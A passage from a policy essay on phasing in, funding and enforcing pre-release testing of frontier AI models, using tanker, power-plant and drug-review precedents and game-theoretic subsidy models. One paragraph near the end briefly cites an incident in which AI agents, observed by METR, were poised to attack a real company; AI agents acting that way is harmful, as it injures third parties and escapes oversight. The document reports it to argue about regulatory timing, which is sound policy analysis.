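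The next requirement was double hulls, which put a second wall between the oil and the sea. The amendments that introduced them took effect on 6 July 1993, according to Slovakia's legal database (Slov-Lex, 2025). The regulations in the Irish Statute Book apply the requirement to tankers delivered on or after 6 July 1996, so shipyards had three years to finish ships of the old design. Existing single-hulled tankers could keep sailing until they reached a certain age, generally 25 years for a ship without segregated ballast tanks and 30 for one that already met the earlier standard.

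Setting the phase-out date by a ship's age protects the owners of newer ships, who would lose the most from early scrapping. Suppose a tanker costs $100 million and loses its value evenly over 25 years. Scrapping it after 10 years would destroy $60 million of value, while scrapping it after 25 would destroy none. The extra five years for ships that met the earlier standard also rewarded owners who had already adjusted. A testing law could similarly reward developers that already submit to outside tests by giving them later dates.

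Governments brought these final dates forward after the single-hulled tankers *Erika* and *Prestige* broke up off France in 1999 and Spain in 2002, and some owners lost years of service they had counted on. An AI developer with a long phase-in would face the same risk after a serious incident.

### Why tanker owners complied

*Regime design matters* (Mitchell, 1994) compared the equipment rule with a rule that limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea. Both rules applied to the same countries over the same period, and owners could save money by breaking either. Compliance with the equipment rule was far higher. An inspector in port can see whether a ship has the right tanks, but catching an illegal discharge means watching the open sea.

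The economist Scott Barrett argued in a 2003 book on environmental treaties that port states, the countries whose ports a ship visits, made adoption self-reinforcing. A port state can turn away a tanker that lacks the required equipment. As more port states do this, owners of non-compliant ships lose more business, so more of them comply, and the next country can impose the rule without losing much trade.

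Suppose a refit costs 8 and access to each of ten ports is worth 2. If three ports require the new tanks, an owner who does nothing loses 6, less than the cost of the refit. If five require them, doing nothing loses 10, so the owner refits and can then use all ten ports. The other five ports can now impose the same rule without losing that ship. This is the critical mass found in network models of adoption, except that governments create it by controlling entry to their ports.

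A national market is the equivalent of a port for frontier models. A regulator can check whether a model has a test certificate more easily than whether its developer works safely, which favours a rule requiring a completed test. Once a developer has paid for the test to enter one large market, meeting the same requirement elsewhere costs little. The wait before release does not spread in the same way, because a developer can release a model immediately in countries that do not require a test and later in those that do, whereas a ship carries its ballast tanks everywhere. Open-weight models can bypass national market controls altogether.

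The threat of exclusion must also be credible. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) argues that a climate treaty must enforce both participation and compliance, perhaps through trade restrictions, but warns that strong restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. A government whose hospitals and banks depend on a foreign developer's models might hesitate to exclude that developer's next model.

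### Later starting dates in Europe and Illinois

The EU recently postponed part of the AI Act's phase-in. Most of the Act's duties on "high-risk" uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover, such as machinery. These duties are separate from those on general-purpose models, but many of the same companies have to prepare for both.

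The amending law took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. It postponed the deadline by 16 months, so companies that had prepared on time had spent money earlier than they needed to, and companies that had done nothing could still comply on time. The postponement was justified because the technical standards that companies needed were late. But firms may now expect the next deadline to move as well and prepare less, which would give legislators another reason to postpone it.

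Illinois's SB 315 delays its yearly audits until 2028. This helps auditors more than large developers, who gain little directly because the audits do not hold up releases. The Institute for Security and Technology says that there is no meaningful pool of outsiders qualified to audit frontier AI today, and that building one will take years. If audits had begun immediately, developers would have competed for a few inexperienced firms.

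By the same reasoning, pre-release testing needs a much shorter phase-in than the tanker rules did. Tanker owners needed decades because tankers last for decades. A frontier developer could fit new procedures into its next one or two models, so a phase-in of about a year would probably cover most of its own adjustment. The examiner may need longer to hire staff, write tests and set up secure computers. Once the phase-in ends, the recurring cost of delay would be the same as without one. For a developer that releases four models a year, a two-year phase-in would avoid eight 30-day waits, but every later model would still wait 30 days.

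The end of state rules also has to be coordinated with the start of federal testing. OpenAI's June blueprint would have Congress override state laws on frontier safety and make evaluation by CAISI compulsory only once the agency has enough expertise and capacity. The institute warns that Congress could override state laws such as California's SB 53 before the federal tests exist. A bill could avoid this gap by keeping state laws in force until federal testing begins, but developers that mainly want relief from those laws would then have to wait.

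### Air-pollution rules that spared old plants

*Grandfathering* exempts existing assets from a new rule, temporarily or permanently. It avoids the cost of altering those assets, which can be much higher than the cost of building new ones to the standard. In *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, Stavins (2005) gives two further reasons why legislators like it. Changing the rules for what a firm has already built seems unfair, and the owners of existing plants can organise against a law, while future owners do not yet know it will affect them. Existing firms may even want strict standards for new plants, because these raise the cost of entry for competitors.

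The drawback is that owners keep exempt assets for longer. Suppose a machine earns 100 a year, and its annual maintenance cost starts at zero and rises steadily by 10 a year. The owner runs it for ten years, until maintenance uses up all its earnings. Ignoring interest, the machine earns 500 after maintenance over its life, so firms will build a new one if it costs 500 or less.

Suppose a standard for new machines raises their cost to 720. Firms stop building them until the price of what they produce has risen by a fifth. A machine then earns 120 a year, runs for 12 years and brings in 720. The exempt machines sell at the same higher price without paying for the standard, so they also run for 12 years instead of 10. If old machines pollute more than new ones, total pollution can rise for a while, and a stricter standard for new machines can make this worse.

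Stavins reports that this happened briefly with American cars. After stricter emission limits for new cars took effect in 1981, new-car sales fell by an estimated 2% to 5% over five years, and people kept their old cars longer. Over the first four years, carbon monoxide emissions were about 1% higher than they would otherwise have been. By 1990 they were 4.5% lower, because most of the old cars were gone.

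Power stations last much longer. Since 1977 a programme called New Source Review has required new coal boilers, but not existing ones, to meet strict limits on sulphur dioxide. In practice this meant installing a *scrubber* to remove the gas from the exhaust. *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) cites official estimates that a scrubber for a 100-megawatt boiler cost $25 million to $150 million, plus up to $2 million a year to run. Legislators expected the exempt boilers to close after about 30 years of service, but more than 40% of the boilers operating in 1977 were still operating in 2018.

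Owners might have kept the boilers this long even without the exemption. To isolate its effect, the published version of the study, *Still Your Grandfather’s Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025), compares exempt boilers with regulated ones while accounting for differences in state rules. The exemption cut a boiler's chance of being retired in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60%. It also kept each boiler running for about 1,150 more hours a year, or about 48 days.

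Taken at face value, those figures imply that the yearly chance of retirement fell from 4% to 1.6%. At constant rates, half of a group of boilers would close within 17 years without the exemption and within 43 years with it.

The cost to the public is less certain. Bialek-Gregory and colleagues put the damage from the additional sulphur dioxide at up to $2.5 billion a year, while the 2022 version of their paper had put it at $65 billion for 1998 alone. The effect on owners' behaviour has the same direction in both versions, and that is the result that matters for other kinds of regulation.

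A boiler lost its exemption if its owner made a major modification that increased its emissions. According to Stavins, this rule discouraged owners from making old plants more efficient, and in some cases from maintaining them properly. It also led to long disputes over whether work counted as maintenance or modification. In 1999 the government sued several electricity companies for allegedly passing off major upgrades as routine repairs.

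### The review of drugs approved before 1962

Legislators can also exempt existing products for a limited time and review them later. Until 1962, American drug manufacturers had to show that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. That year Congress began requiring evidence of effectiveness too, both for new drugs and for those approved since 1938. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked the National Academy of Sciences to examine the evidence for the older drugs, which generally stayed on sale during the review.

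By 1984 the review had covered 3,443 products. The FDA had found 2,225 effective and 1,051 ineffective, and had not yet settled the remaining 167. A permanent exemption would have kept the ineffective products, nearly a third of the total, on the market. But the review was still unfinished 22 years after the law passed, and some of the ineffective drugs had been sold for much of that time. Manufacturers of doubtful drugs had a strong incentive to prolong the review because they could keep selling the drugs until it ended.

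The EU AI Act also gives existing models a temporary exemption. Developers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, while newer models have had to comply from the start. High-risk systems already on sale when the rules for them take effect are generally exempt unless the developer later makes significant changes to the design. This exemption has no end date for most private companies, so it is closer to the American rule for old boilers.

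### Why AI models are unlike power stations

Exempting existing frontier models should do much less harm than exempting existing coal boilers. The median leading model keeps its lead for seven weeks, so the lead could pass through about 15 models in the two years the EU allows. Many of the exempt models will have lost most of their customers before the exemption ends.

Developers also have less incentive to keep an old model than power plant owners have to keep an old boiler. A boiler's owner could save tens of millions of dollars by keeping it and still produce much the same electricity. A developer that kept selling an old model to avoid a 30-day review would fall behind its rivals. In the earlier illustration, it would lose twice as much revenue by giving up the new model for even two months as it would from the review.

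Old boilers pollute more than new ones, so exempting existing plants from the air-pollution rules spared the worst polluters. The newest AI models, by contrast, are generally the most capable and usually the most dangerous, and a rule that exempts existing models still covers new ones. The developer's long-lived asset is its data centre, which may operate for decades in some form, but the examiner tests the model that runs there. A limit on the data centre, for example on its electricity supply, would be more like the power-station case.

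Some of the problems would remain, because open-weight models can stay in use long after their developers move on, and a developer could keep an exempt model in service through a series of updates, each too small to count as a new release. Rules about modification would then matter as much as they did for boilers. If every change to a model's safeguards triggered a new review, a developer might postpone a safety repair. A law could avoid this by excusing repairs that do not make the model more capable, though the examiner would need a way to check that they do not.

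A cut-off date also gives developers a reason to release models early. Suppose a law requiring a 30-day review takes effect on 1 July. A developer that expects to finish a model on 10 July could then launch it on 9 August. Releasing it on 30 June instead would avoid the test and add 40 days of sales, but would cut ten days of preparation. Legislators could weaken this incentive by exempting only models that were on sale when they introduced the bill, or by reviewing exempt models soon after the cut-off.

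### How a deadline limits the cost of delay

A *review deadline* is the most valuable of these tools to a large incumbent, because delay is probably its largest cost. Reviews without a deadline can take very long. Bialek and colleagues cite a finding that permits for new coal boilers took 496 days on average between 2002 and 2014. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) cites a government estimate that the average federal environmental impact statement takes 1,675 days, more than four and a half years. A wait of 496 days would be about ten times as long as a frontier model typically stays in the lead.

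With a firm 30-day limit, the developer knows the longest wait it can face and can promise its customers a release date. How reliable that date is depends on what happens if the examiner misses the deadline. A law can let the developer release the model, give the examiner more time, or keep the model off the market until the review is complete. The delay is limited only under the first option, or under the second if the extension has a time limit.

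OpenAI's blueprint takes the first approach, default approval, even if CAISI misses the deadline only because it lacks staff or hardware. In a critique of this clause published on 18 June 2026, 16 days after the blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology argued that automatic permission inverts the usual logic of precaution, because the model ships if the regulator is too busy. Since CAISI could not block a release anyway, the default would remove the only thing the developer still had to wait for.

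Developers would still have to disclose the findings of any completed evaluation and could be liable for severe harm. The institute considers disclosure and liability together workable for most of the risks in the blueprint. They are weakest for catastrophes, because neither disclosure nor a later lawsuit can undo one.

### What happens when the examiner is too busy

A review deadline can easily lead to automatic release. Suppose developers submit 24 models a year, each review takes one team of examiners 25 days, and the law allows a model to be released after 30 days even if its review is unfinished. One team can complete 14 reviews a year, so at least ten models would be released without a finished review. Two teams could complete 28, which seems like enough.

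It is enough only if the models arrive at regular intervals. In November 2025 four leading developers released new models within 12 days. Suppose four models reach the two teams on days 0, 4, 8 and 12:

| Model | Submitted | Review could start | Review could finish | 30-day deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Day 0 | Day 0 | Day 25 | Day 30 |
| Second | Day 4 | Day 4 | Day 29 | Day 34 |
| Third | Day 8 | Day 25 | Day 50 | Day 38 |
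| Fourth | Day 12 | Day 29 | Day 54 | Day 42 |

The third and fourth models would be released before their reviews were complete, even though the agency has enough staff for the year's total workload. Their developers would know this in advance, so a developer with something to hide could choose to submit when the examiners were already busy.

The institute suggests a time-limited extension as an alternative to automatic release. In this case, an extension of up to 30 days would let the teams finish all four reviews. The third and fourth developers would each wait 42 days instead of 30, a considerable but predictable delay. The American AI Security Act already includes an extension of this length.

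An extension helps with a temporary rush but not with a permanent shortage of testing capacity. If the agency had only one team, its backlog would grow by about ten models a year, and soon no fixed extension would be long enough. The institute notes that Obernolte and Trahan's draft House bill implied funding of roughly $100 million a year for CAISI. It expects the agency to find it harder to hire experts at salaries competitive with the industry's and to build classified computing facilities than to cover the computing cost of running tests.

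Default approval also gives developers less reason to support funding for the agency that reviews their models. Under a law that blocks release until the review is complete, developers benefit from a well-staffed agency because it works faster. Under default approval, a developer that dislikes the tests can support the mandate in public and quietly oppose the money to carry it out. Congress could counter this by suspending default approval whenever the agency's funding fell below a set level, but developers would then bear the risk that Congress failed to fund the reviews.

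Legislators need to define the start of the review period as carefully as its length. If a 30-day period began when a developer handed over the model, the developer could supply the necessary documents three weeks later and leave the examiner nine days. The law could instead start the period only when the file is complete and pause it while the examiner waits for the developer's answers. But an examiner could misuse these powers by wrongly declaring files incomplete, so developers would reasonably ask for limits on them.

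### Starting the duties when AI can do the work

O'Keefe and Frazier propose an *automatability trigger*, which would bring a regulation into force only when AI could largely automate compliance with it. They expect future AI systems to perform many compliance tasks cheaply, including running safety tests, trying to break a model's safeguards, monitoring for incidents and writing reports for regulators. The two generally take opposite sides on how strictly to regulate AI, and they offer the trigger as a way to reduce the disagreement over timing.

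Their sample law deals with sending a model's weights abroad without authorisation. It covers models that cost more than $10 million in computing to train and that would make it much easier for someone without advanced training to engineer a pathogen. The law would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce determined that an automated system could identify such models. The system would have to:

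- wrongly flag no more than 1% of harmless models, and miss no more than 1% of dangerous ones
- cost no more than $10,000 per model and be available to every covered firm on fair terms
- produce a summary that a person could easily check.

All these numbers are placeholders for legislators to change. The trigger has an advantage over thresholds of computing power or revenue because it limits how much any firm pays for compliance, not just which firms pay. With the trigger in place, software companies would also know that a market for compliance tools was coming, and might develop the tools faster.

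The accuracy requirement would be hard to verify. To be 95% confident that a system misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, an examiner would need to see it catch about 300 of them in a row. Nobody has 300 frontier models known to help people make pathogens, and building them for the test would be reckless. Examiners could use small artificial examples, but success on those might not carry over to frontier models. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that it would be difficult to define and measure what such tools can do, and that a malicious developer could use the detection system's verdicts to train a more dangerous model.

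Large incumbents would gain less than small firms from such a trigger, because automation lowers the cost of tests and paperwork, which is already small compared with a large developer's budget. O'Keefe and Frazier accept that automation cannot reduce the cost of a waiting period fixed by law. However, the examiner could use the same technology to finish its review sooner, and a legislature could then shorten the waiting period. Most of the proposed laws for frontier models already exempt the smaller developers that would gain more.

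The most serious objection to a trigger, as O'Keefe and Frazier concede, is that it makes late regulation more likely if dangerous abilities develop faster than automated compliance. The Hugging Face attack suggests that this is a real possibility. The AI access that METR needed to read the agents' messages was worth about 40 times the price limit in the sample law. If a similar limit had governed a duty to examine agents, the agents would have attacked a real company before the duty began.

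The trigger could also let developers delay their own regulation. Those best placed to build a cheap, accurate testing tool are often the ones the duty would cover, and they could keep a working tool for internal use or sell it for slightly more than the price limit. A fixed latest date would reduce both problems. The duty would begin when the tools were ready or on that date, whichever came first, so a developer that held the tools back would only make its own compliance more expensive.

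## Subsidies, shared testing capacity and legal protection

Better timing lowers the adjustment cost of a mandate but doesn't eliminate it. A government can cover part of the remaining cost by paying developers to test or by testing their models itself. It can also remove legal risks that needlessly raise the cost of testing.

### Four ways to get two firms to test

In the two-developer game with an adjustment cost of 6, each firm gets 4 if both adopt the testing standard and 0 if neither does. A firm that adopts alone loses 9, while its rival gains 2. Both firms would gain by adopting together, but a firm that thinks its rival is equally likely to adopt or not expects −2.5 from adopting and 1 from keeping its present practice.

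The government can close this gap by paying each adopter 3.5. A slightly larger payment makes joint adoption risk-dominant, at a total cost of about 7.

It could instead pay just over 9 to one firm. That firm comes out slightly ahead even if it adopts alone, so it adopts regardless of what it expects its rival to do. The rival can see this and adopts without being paid, because it gets 4 from adopting and 2 from holding out. Paying one firm costs about 2 more than paying both and treats two identical firms very differently, but it does not depend on the firms' beliefs about each other.

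A guarantee is cheaper because the government promises one firm the same sum but pays it only if the firm's rival stays out. The firm no longer has to fear adopting alone, so it adopts, the rival follows, and the government pays nothing. Deposit insurance prevents bank runs in much the same way. But the promise has to be credible, and it can fail. If the rival's adjustment cost is above 8, the rival stays out and the government pays 9 to have one developer tested.

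Finally, the government could impose an expected penalty of 3.5 on non-adopters, for example a fine of 7 that they have a 50% chance of paying. This raises the incentive to adopt by the same amount as the first subsidy. It costs the public almost nothing, but it requires a law, and it leaves each firm with 4 instead of 7.5, so firms would lobby harder against it.

| Policy | When a firm adopts | Public cost if both adopt | Firms' payoffs |
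|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 to each adopter | If it gives its rival at least an even chance of adopting | 7 | 7.5 and 7.5 |
| Just over 9 to one firm | Whatever that firm expects; the other follows | Just over 9 | 13 and 4 |
| Just over 9 to one firm, only if its rival stays out | Whatever that firm expects; the other follows | 0 | 4 and 4 |
| Expected penalty of 3.5 on each non-adopter | If it gives its rival at least an even chance of adopting | 0 | 4 and 4 |

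If the adjustment cost of 6 represents the $80 million that a 30-day wait cost in the earlier illustration, when it only postponed sales, then the gap of 3.5 is roughly $47 million per firm for each new model. That is many times the likely price of a test, so offering the test free would close only a small part of the gap.

### How large a subsidy should be

So far, the even odds have been an assumption. *Unraveling Coordination Problems* (Heijmans, 2023) shows that they can follow from uncertainty about payoffs. In its model, adopting becomes more attractive as more players adopt, but each player has only a slightly wrong private estimate of how valuable adopting is. The government announces its subsidies before anyone learns the true value.

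A player with a very favourable estimate adopts regardless of what the others do. One with a slightly less favourable estimate knows that the others' estimates are close to its own and that some may be high enough to make adoption certain, so it adopts too. The same reasoning extends to lower and lower estimates, and it also works upwards from estimates so poor that a player would never adopt. The two chains of reasoning meet at a single threshold. A player at that threshold cannot tell whether the others' estimates are higher or lower than its own, so it treats every possible number of other adopters as equally likely.

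For a game with *N* players, the subsidy that produces a chosen threshold is approximately

*s* = *c* − *x* − [*w*(0) + *w*(1) + … + *w*(*N* − 1)]/*N*.

Here *c* is what a player gets by not adopting, *x* is the underlying value of adoption at which the government wants players to start adopting, and *w*(*n*) is the additional benefit when *n* others adopt. In the two-developer game, the adjustment cost of 6 replaces *c* − *x*. Apart from that cost, adopting is worth 8 more than not adopting if the rival adopts, and 3 less if it doesn't. The average is 2.5, so the subsidy is 6 − 2.5 = 3.5, as before.

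This is much less than 9 because each firm's subsidy also reassures the other. A firm that knows its rival will be subsidized has more reason to expect the rival to adopt, which makes its own adoption safer, and this in turn reassures the rival. The effect depends on the subsidies being public. Earlier economists, who assumed that everyone knew the payoffs, often recommended paying some players enough to adopt whatever the others did. Heijmans's formula gives identical players identical subsidies, all smaller than that amount.

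A larger subsidy can do harm if the government has to set it before anyone knows the adjustment cost. The firms gain from joint adoption if the cost is below 10, and a subsidy of 7.5 makes them adopt at any cost up to 10. A subsidy of 9 makes them adopt at any cost up to 11.5. If the cost is 11, they adopt, each firm is 1 worse off before counting the subsidy, and the public pays 18. Heijmans proves the general result that too large a subsidy can make identical players coordinate on adoption when all of them would be better off not adopting.

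He gives nuclear power as an example. Hyman Rickover of the US Navy preferred light-water reactors, and his early support helped them dominate the industry. Later research suggests two competing designs were better. A government could similarly pay developers to adopt a test that turns out to measure the wrong thing, and the payment would make the test harder to abandon.

Heijmans's definition of harmful adoption counts only the players' own payoffs, so it leaves out any public benefit of testing. To apply the formula, a government would also need to know each firm's costs, which are common knowledge in the model but not in practice.

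### Subsidies that can end

A subsidy may be needed only until adoption sustains itself. *Facilitating adoption of Internet technologies and services with externalities via cost subsidization* (Weber, 2016) models online services that become more useful as more people join. The provider charges a reduced price until the service has enough users to attract the rest at full price. A generous subsidy can cost no more in total than a small one, because it can end sooner.

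Weber's mechanism involves a large crowd of users, but it also works in the five-firm example, where each adopter gains 2 for every other adopter. With costs of 0, 1, 5, 5 and 7, only the first two firms adopt, because the third would pay 5 for a gain of 4. If the government pays the third firm just over 1, it joins, and the last two follow. The third firm now gains 8, which exceeds its cost of 5, so the government can stop paying. A temporary payment of about 1 raises the firms' combined net gain from 3 to 22.

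If the fifth firm's cost were 9, the government would have to pay indefinitely to keep that firm testing, because it would gain only 8 from the others. If testing mainly protects the public and does little for other developers, adoption never becomes self-sustaining. Ending the subsidy would then end the testing, unless a mandate had replaced the subsidy.

### Whether the public should pay rich companies

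Frontier developers can afford to test their models, but Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, defends subsidies because they can change how even a rich company spends its next dollar. The Orphan Drug Act of 1983 gave drug companies a tax credit for work on rare diseases, which they already had the money to do but preferred to spend elsewhere. In the following decades, regulators approved hundreds of drugs for rare diseases. Arbel sees a similar problem at OpenAI, which promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured but gave the team only 1% to 2%.

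The comparison is imperfect because officials can recognise a drug for a rare disease more easily than safety research. Arbel acknowledges that models often score better on safety benchmarks simply because they have become more capable. He expects little cheating, since developers already have strong incentives to invest in capabilities and would risk their reputations for a modest subsidy.

But a company can legitimately claim the subsidy for work it would have done anyway. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion a year on safety, and a 10% tax credit leads it to spend $1.05 billion. The public pays $105 million for $50 million of additional work. Paying developers to complete outside tests would waste less, because most do not yet submit to such tests in full and an examiner can confirm that a test took place.

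Subsidised computing has similar problems. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager model developers that divide their spending between safety and performance. If the developers are alike and extra computing improves performance faster than safety, cheaper computing makes them less safe. Subsidising a developer that is much more cautious than its rivals usually helps, but subsidising one that is only slightly more cautious can increase the danger.

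If a government limited the subsidy to computing for safety work, the developer might move its own chips from safety to performance, leaving the balance between the two unchanged. Giving the computing power to outside testers avoids this and also helps with the usage caps that testers complain about.

### Free government testing

CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute already subsidize developers in kind by testing models for free. A government tester can also reuse an expensive test on several companies' models and use classified knowledge.

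The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the government to do all the required testing at first. Its paper *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* argues that no healthy market of private verifiers exists today. It proposes dedicated funding, along with hiring and pay powers for experts like those of a US national laboratory. A standing team would also inspect each developer's safety practices, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks.

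Obernolte and Trahan's earlier draft bill would have given CAISI $100 million a year through 2029, according to Daniel King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation. If 24 models a year needed a review, that would be about $4.2 million per model, near the top of the likely cost range for a serious test. The money would therefore probably cover the tests, but it would also have to pay for the agency's other work.

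The agency also needs spare capacity. In the earlier example, two teams of examiners received four models within 12 days and finished two of the reviews late. Four teams would have finished every review on time. But with 24 reviews a year, each taking 25 days, those teams would spend only 41% of their time on reviews. They could use the rest to build new tests, but a legislature looking for savings might consider them idle.

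Free testing lowers the developer's adjustment cost mainly if it is fast. Halving a 30-day wait would save the developer in the illustration about $40 million, far more than the price of the test. A developer should therefore be willing to pay several million dollars for a faster review.

### What happened when drug companies paid for reviews

American drug companies have paid such fees since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. Reviews had been slow, so Congress let the FDA charge companies and use the money to hire more reviewers. In return, the agency accepted targets for how quickly it would reach decisions. It now charges more than $4 million for a full application.

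The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. Carpenter, Chernew and colleagues concluded in 2003 that approvals sped up because there were more reviewers, regardless of who paid their salaries. An AI testing agency might therefore do as well on ordinary public funding, if Congress provided enough of it every year.

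The effect on safety is disputed. According to the same auditor's report, manufacturers withdrew for safety reasons 3.1% of the new drugs approved from 1985 to 1992 and 3.5% of those approved from 1993 to 2000. The difference is small and based on few withdrawals. In 2008 Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported that drugs approved just before a review deadline were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later. FDA officials disputed their data.

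Faster reviews gave patients useful drugs sooner, even if they also let through more harmful ones. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues estimated in 2008 that this faster access saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that no more than about 56,000 were lost to drugs later withdrawn. The comparison applies poorly to frontier AI, where a single failure could cause much more harm than a single bad drug.

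The drug law has some features that would be useful in a testing mandate. A company owes the fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug, so the agency gains no fee revenue by approving it. If the agency misses its target for completing a review, the drug stays off the market, whereas under default approval a model could be released.

Dependence on fees would be a greater problem for an AI testing agency than it is for the FDA. Hundreds of companies pay the FDA, but if five developers financed a testing agency equally, each would supply a fifth of its budget. Congress has to renew the drug fees every five years, and the industry negotiates the terms with the FDA each time. Five AI developers could use similar negotiations to ask for quicker or easier tests. Congress could reduce their bargaining power by setting an annual charge in law, which would also pay for examiners on standby between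 releases.

### Verifiers who compete for customers

The FRONTIER Act would use licensed private verifiers instead. King argues that these verifiers would compete on price, speed and reputation, and that the work would attract former AI company engineers and insurance experts. A verifier that did biased or careless work could lose its licence.

Verifiers would probably compete most on speed if a law barred release until they had finished. A verifier that took 20 days instead of 30 would save the developer in the illustration about $27 million, more than any plausible discount on the test. The FRONTIER Act does not make developers wait, so its verifiers would compete more on price and on how little they disrupted the developer's work.

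Developers would also have reason to choose a lenient verifier, and under the FRONTIER Act each very large developer would choose its own. A developer with a weak safety plan may prefer an examiner who is unlikely to notice the weakness, although King expects developers to avoid a verifier with a reputation for incompetence. The threat of losing its licence deters a verifier from leniency only if the government would find out.

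Evidence from India suggests that it matters who chooses the auditor. Factories in the state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues reported in 2013, some factories instead received randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a central fund and subject to spot checks. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it does not show how much of the improvement came from assignment alone.

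ARI proposes something similar. Private verifiers would begin work in a risk area only after the government certified that enough qualified ones existed. At first, each developer would choose one verifier for that area, and the government would also conduct its own examination. Later, the government could assign a second verifier to take over most of its part. It would still carry out some examinations in every area to check the verifiers' work. If both examinations take place at the same time, the second adds little expense compared with the cost of delay.

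### Paying verifiers to stay alert

The government could also pay verifiers itself, and how it pays them would affect how thoroughly they check. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) extends the race model of Han and colleagues to include private regulators. A regulator can invest in good detection methods, at a cost of 1, or not invest and detect nothing. AI companies see whether it has invested before they decide whether to take precautions.

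It may seem efficient to pay regulators only when they catch a company behaving unsafely. But companies behave safely when they face a regulator with good methods, so that regulator catches nobody and earns no reward. The alternative is to pay every regulator and take the money back if it misses unsafe behaviour. With a payment of 1.2, and companies that take precautions only when a regulator has invested, the payoffs are:

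| Payment rule | Regulator invests | Regulator doesn't invest |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 only for catching unsafe behaviour | −1 | 0 |
| 1.2 unless it misses unsafe behaviour | 0.2 | 0 |

Under the first rule, regulators in the simulations stop investing and companies behave as if there were no regulation. Under the second, many regulators invest and more companies take precautions. Some regulators still become complacent after companies have behaved well for a while, and companies then start taking risks again.

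Bova and colleagues warn against paying regulators too much, because generous payments keep them investing even where the risks are low, and the resulting enforcement slows useful development. A government regulator with the same detection rate would deter more dangerous behaviour than a market of private ones, but it would also slow more harmless work. How the two compare depends on the public harm in the model, since slowing harmless work matters much less when the harm to outsiders is large.

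The second rule depends on someone discovering what the verifier missed, so private verifiers do not remove the need for a capable government tester. A verifier that skips the investment saves 1 and risks its payment of 1.2, so it will invest only if the chance that the government discovers a failure is above 83%. If the chance is 25%, the payment at risk has to be above 4. Losing a licence could cost a verifier far more than that, so revocation is a useful addition to fees.

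The model also has 50 companies and 50 regulators that learn by copying whoever does best. A real market would have a few large developers, and a verifier's survival could depend on whether any one of them hired it.

### Liability and insurance

A developer that tests thoroughly creates a record of what its model can do. If the model later helps someone commit a crime, the victims' lawyers can use that record to argue that the developer knew of the danger. Liability protection reduces this legal risk. A law could bar the use of test results as evidence of fault, or require courts to presume that a developer took reasonable care if it passed an approved test. The first version of California's SB 813, in 2025, would have given certified developers a defence in some injury lawsuits.

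However, a protected developer has less reason to look for dangers the test does not cover. It may also lobby to keep the test easy, since an easy test would give the same protection. A presumption that victims can rebut is safer than full immunity, because a developer that ignored a known danger could still lose in court. Some protection may develop without new law. Arbel notes that once good practice becomes established, courts can use it as the standard of reasonable care.

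Insurers can reward testing with lower premiums. If a test and the repairs that follow it cut the yearly chance of a $10 billion claim from 1% to 0.5%, a fair premium falls by $50 million, which would offset more than half of the $80 million cost of the wait. Insurers can also inspect a developer's practices, refuse to cover dangerous ones and pay for safety research.

But an insured company has less to lose from an accident, a problem economists call *moral hazard*. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's inspections and conditions more than make up for this. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that this is most likely for catastrophic accidents that mainly hurt people other than the company's customers. These people can't punish the company by taking their business elsewhere, as customers can. A company also cannot pay out more than it owns, so without insurance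 it may ignore any part of a possible loss that exceeds its assets.

Trout thinks an insurance market of this kind is unlikely to develop without a legal requirement, because ordinary policies usually exclude catastrophes. He proposes a mandate that covers only catastrophic risks and encourages the leading developers to form a specialised insurer, preferably one they own jointly. The mandate would bar a developer from using an insurer it owns alone, because the developer would still bear the risk. Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance but did not fund his paper.

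The main doubt is whether insurers can price the risk. They set car premiums using data from millions of accidents, but they have no losses from an AI catastrophe to study yet. An insurer that underestimated the risk might sell cheap cover to developers that should not be insured at all. A government could use insurers' inspections to supplement mandatory tests, but it would be unwise to replace the tests with insurance premiums.

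### Overlapping state and foreign rules

Replacing several state standards with one national standard would spare developers from repeating tests, audits and reports. King warns that contradictory state laws could force a company to make separate products for different states. The FRONTIER Act's limits on new state laws are narrower than those in its earlier draft, which more than 200 state legislators from 42 states opposed in a letter.

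For pre-release testing, the saving is still mostly hypothetical, because no state yet makes a developer wait. If four states each required a separate $1 million test, replacing them with one federal test would save a developer $3 million. If each required a separate 30-day review, the four reviews would take 120 days in succession but only 30 if they ran at the same time. A federal law could therefore remove most of the potential delay just by requiring the reviews to run simultaneously.

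Opponents fear that a weak federal law would displace stronger state laws and that Congress would then fail to update it. ARI's proposal tries to avoid both problems. Developers that met the federal standard would automatically satisfy any equivalent or weaker state rule, but states could still pass stricter ones. Developers would therefore avoid duplicate work but could still face additional duties. The federal law would also expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

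Mutual recognition of test results between countries would also reduce developers' testing costs. Without it, a developer would have to pay for a test in each country and might have to give several governments access to an unreleased model.

Recognizing another country's test results depends on trusting its examiner. European aviation authorities normally rely heavily on American checks of American aircraft. But after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, they insisted on their own review before it could return to service, and cleared it about two months after the Americans did. AI testing has a further problem, because a government may refuse to explain a test that uses classified information. Google DeepMind's July 2026 plan would require models from any country to pass the American test, and does not provide for recognizing foreign results.

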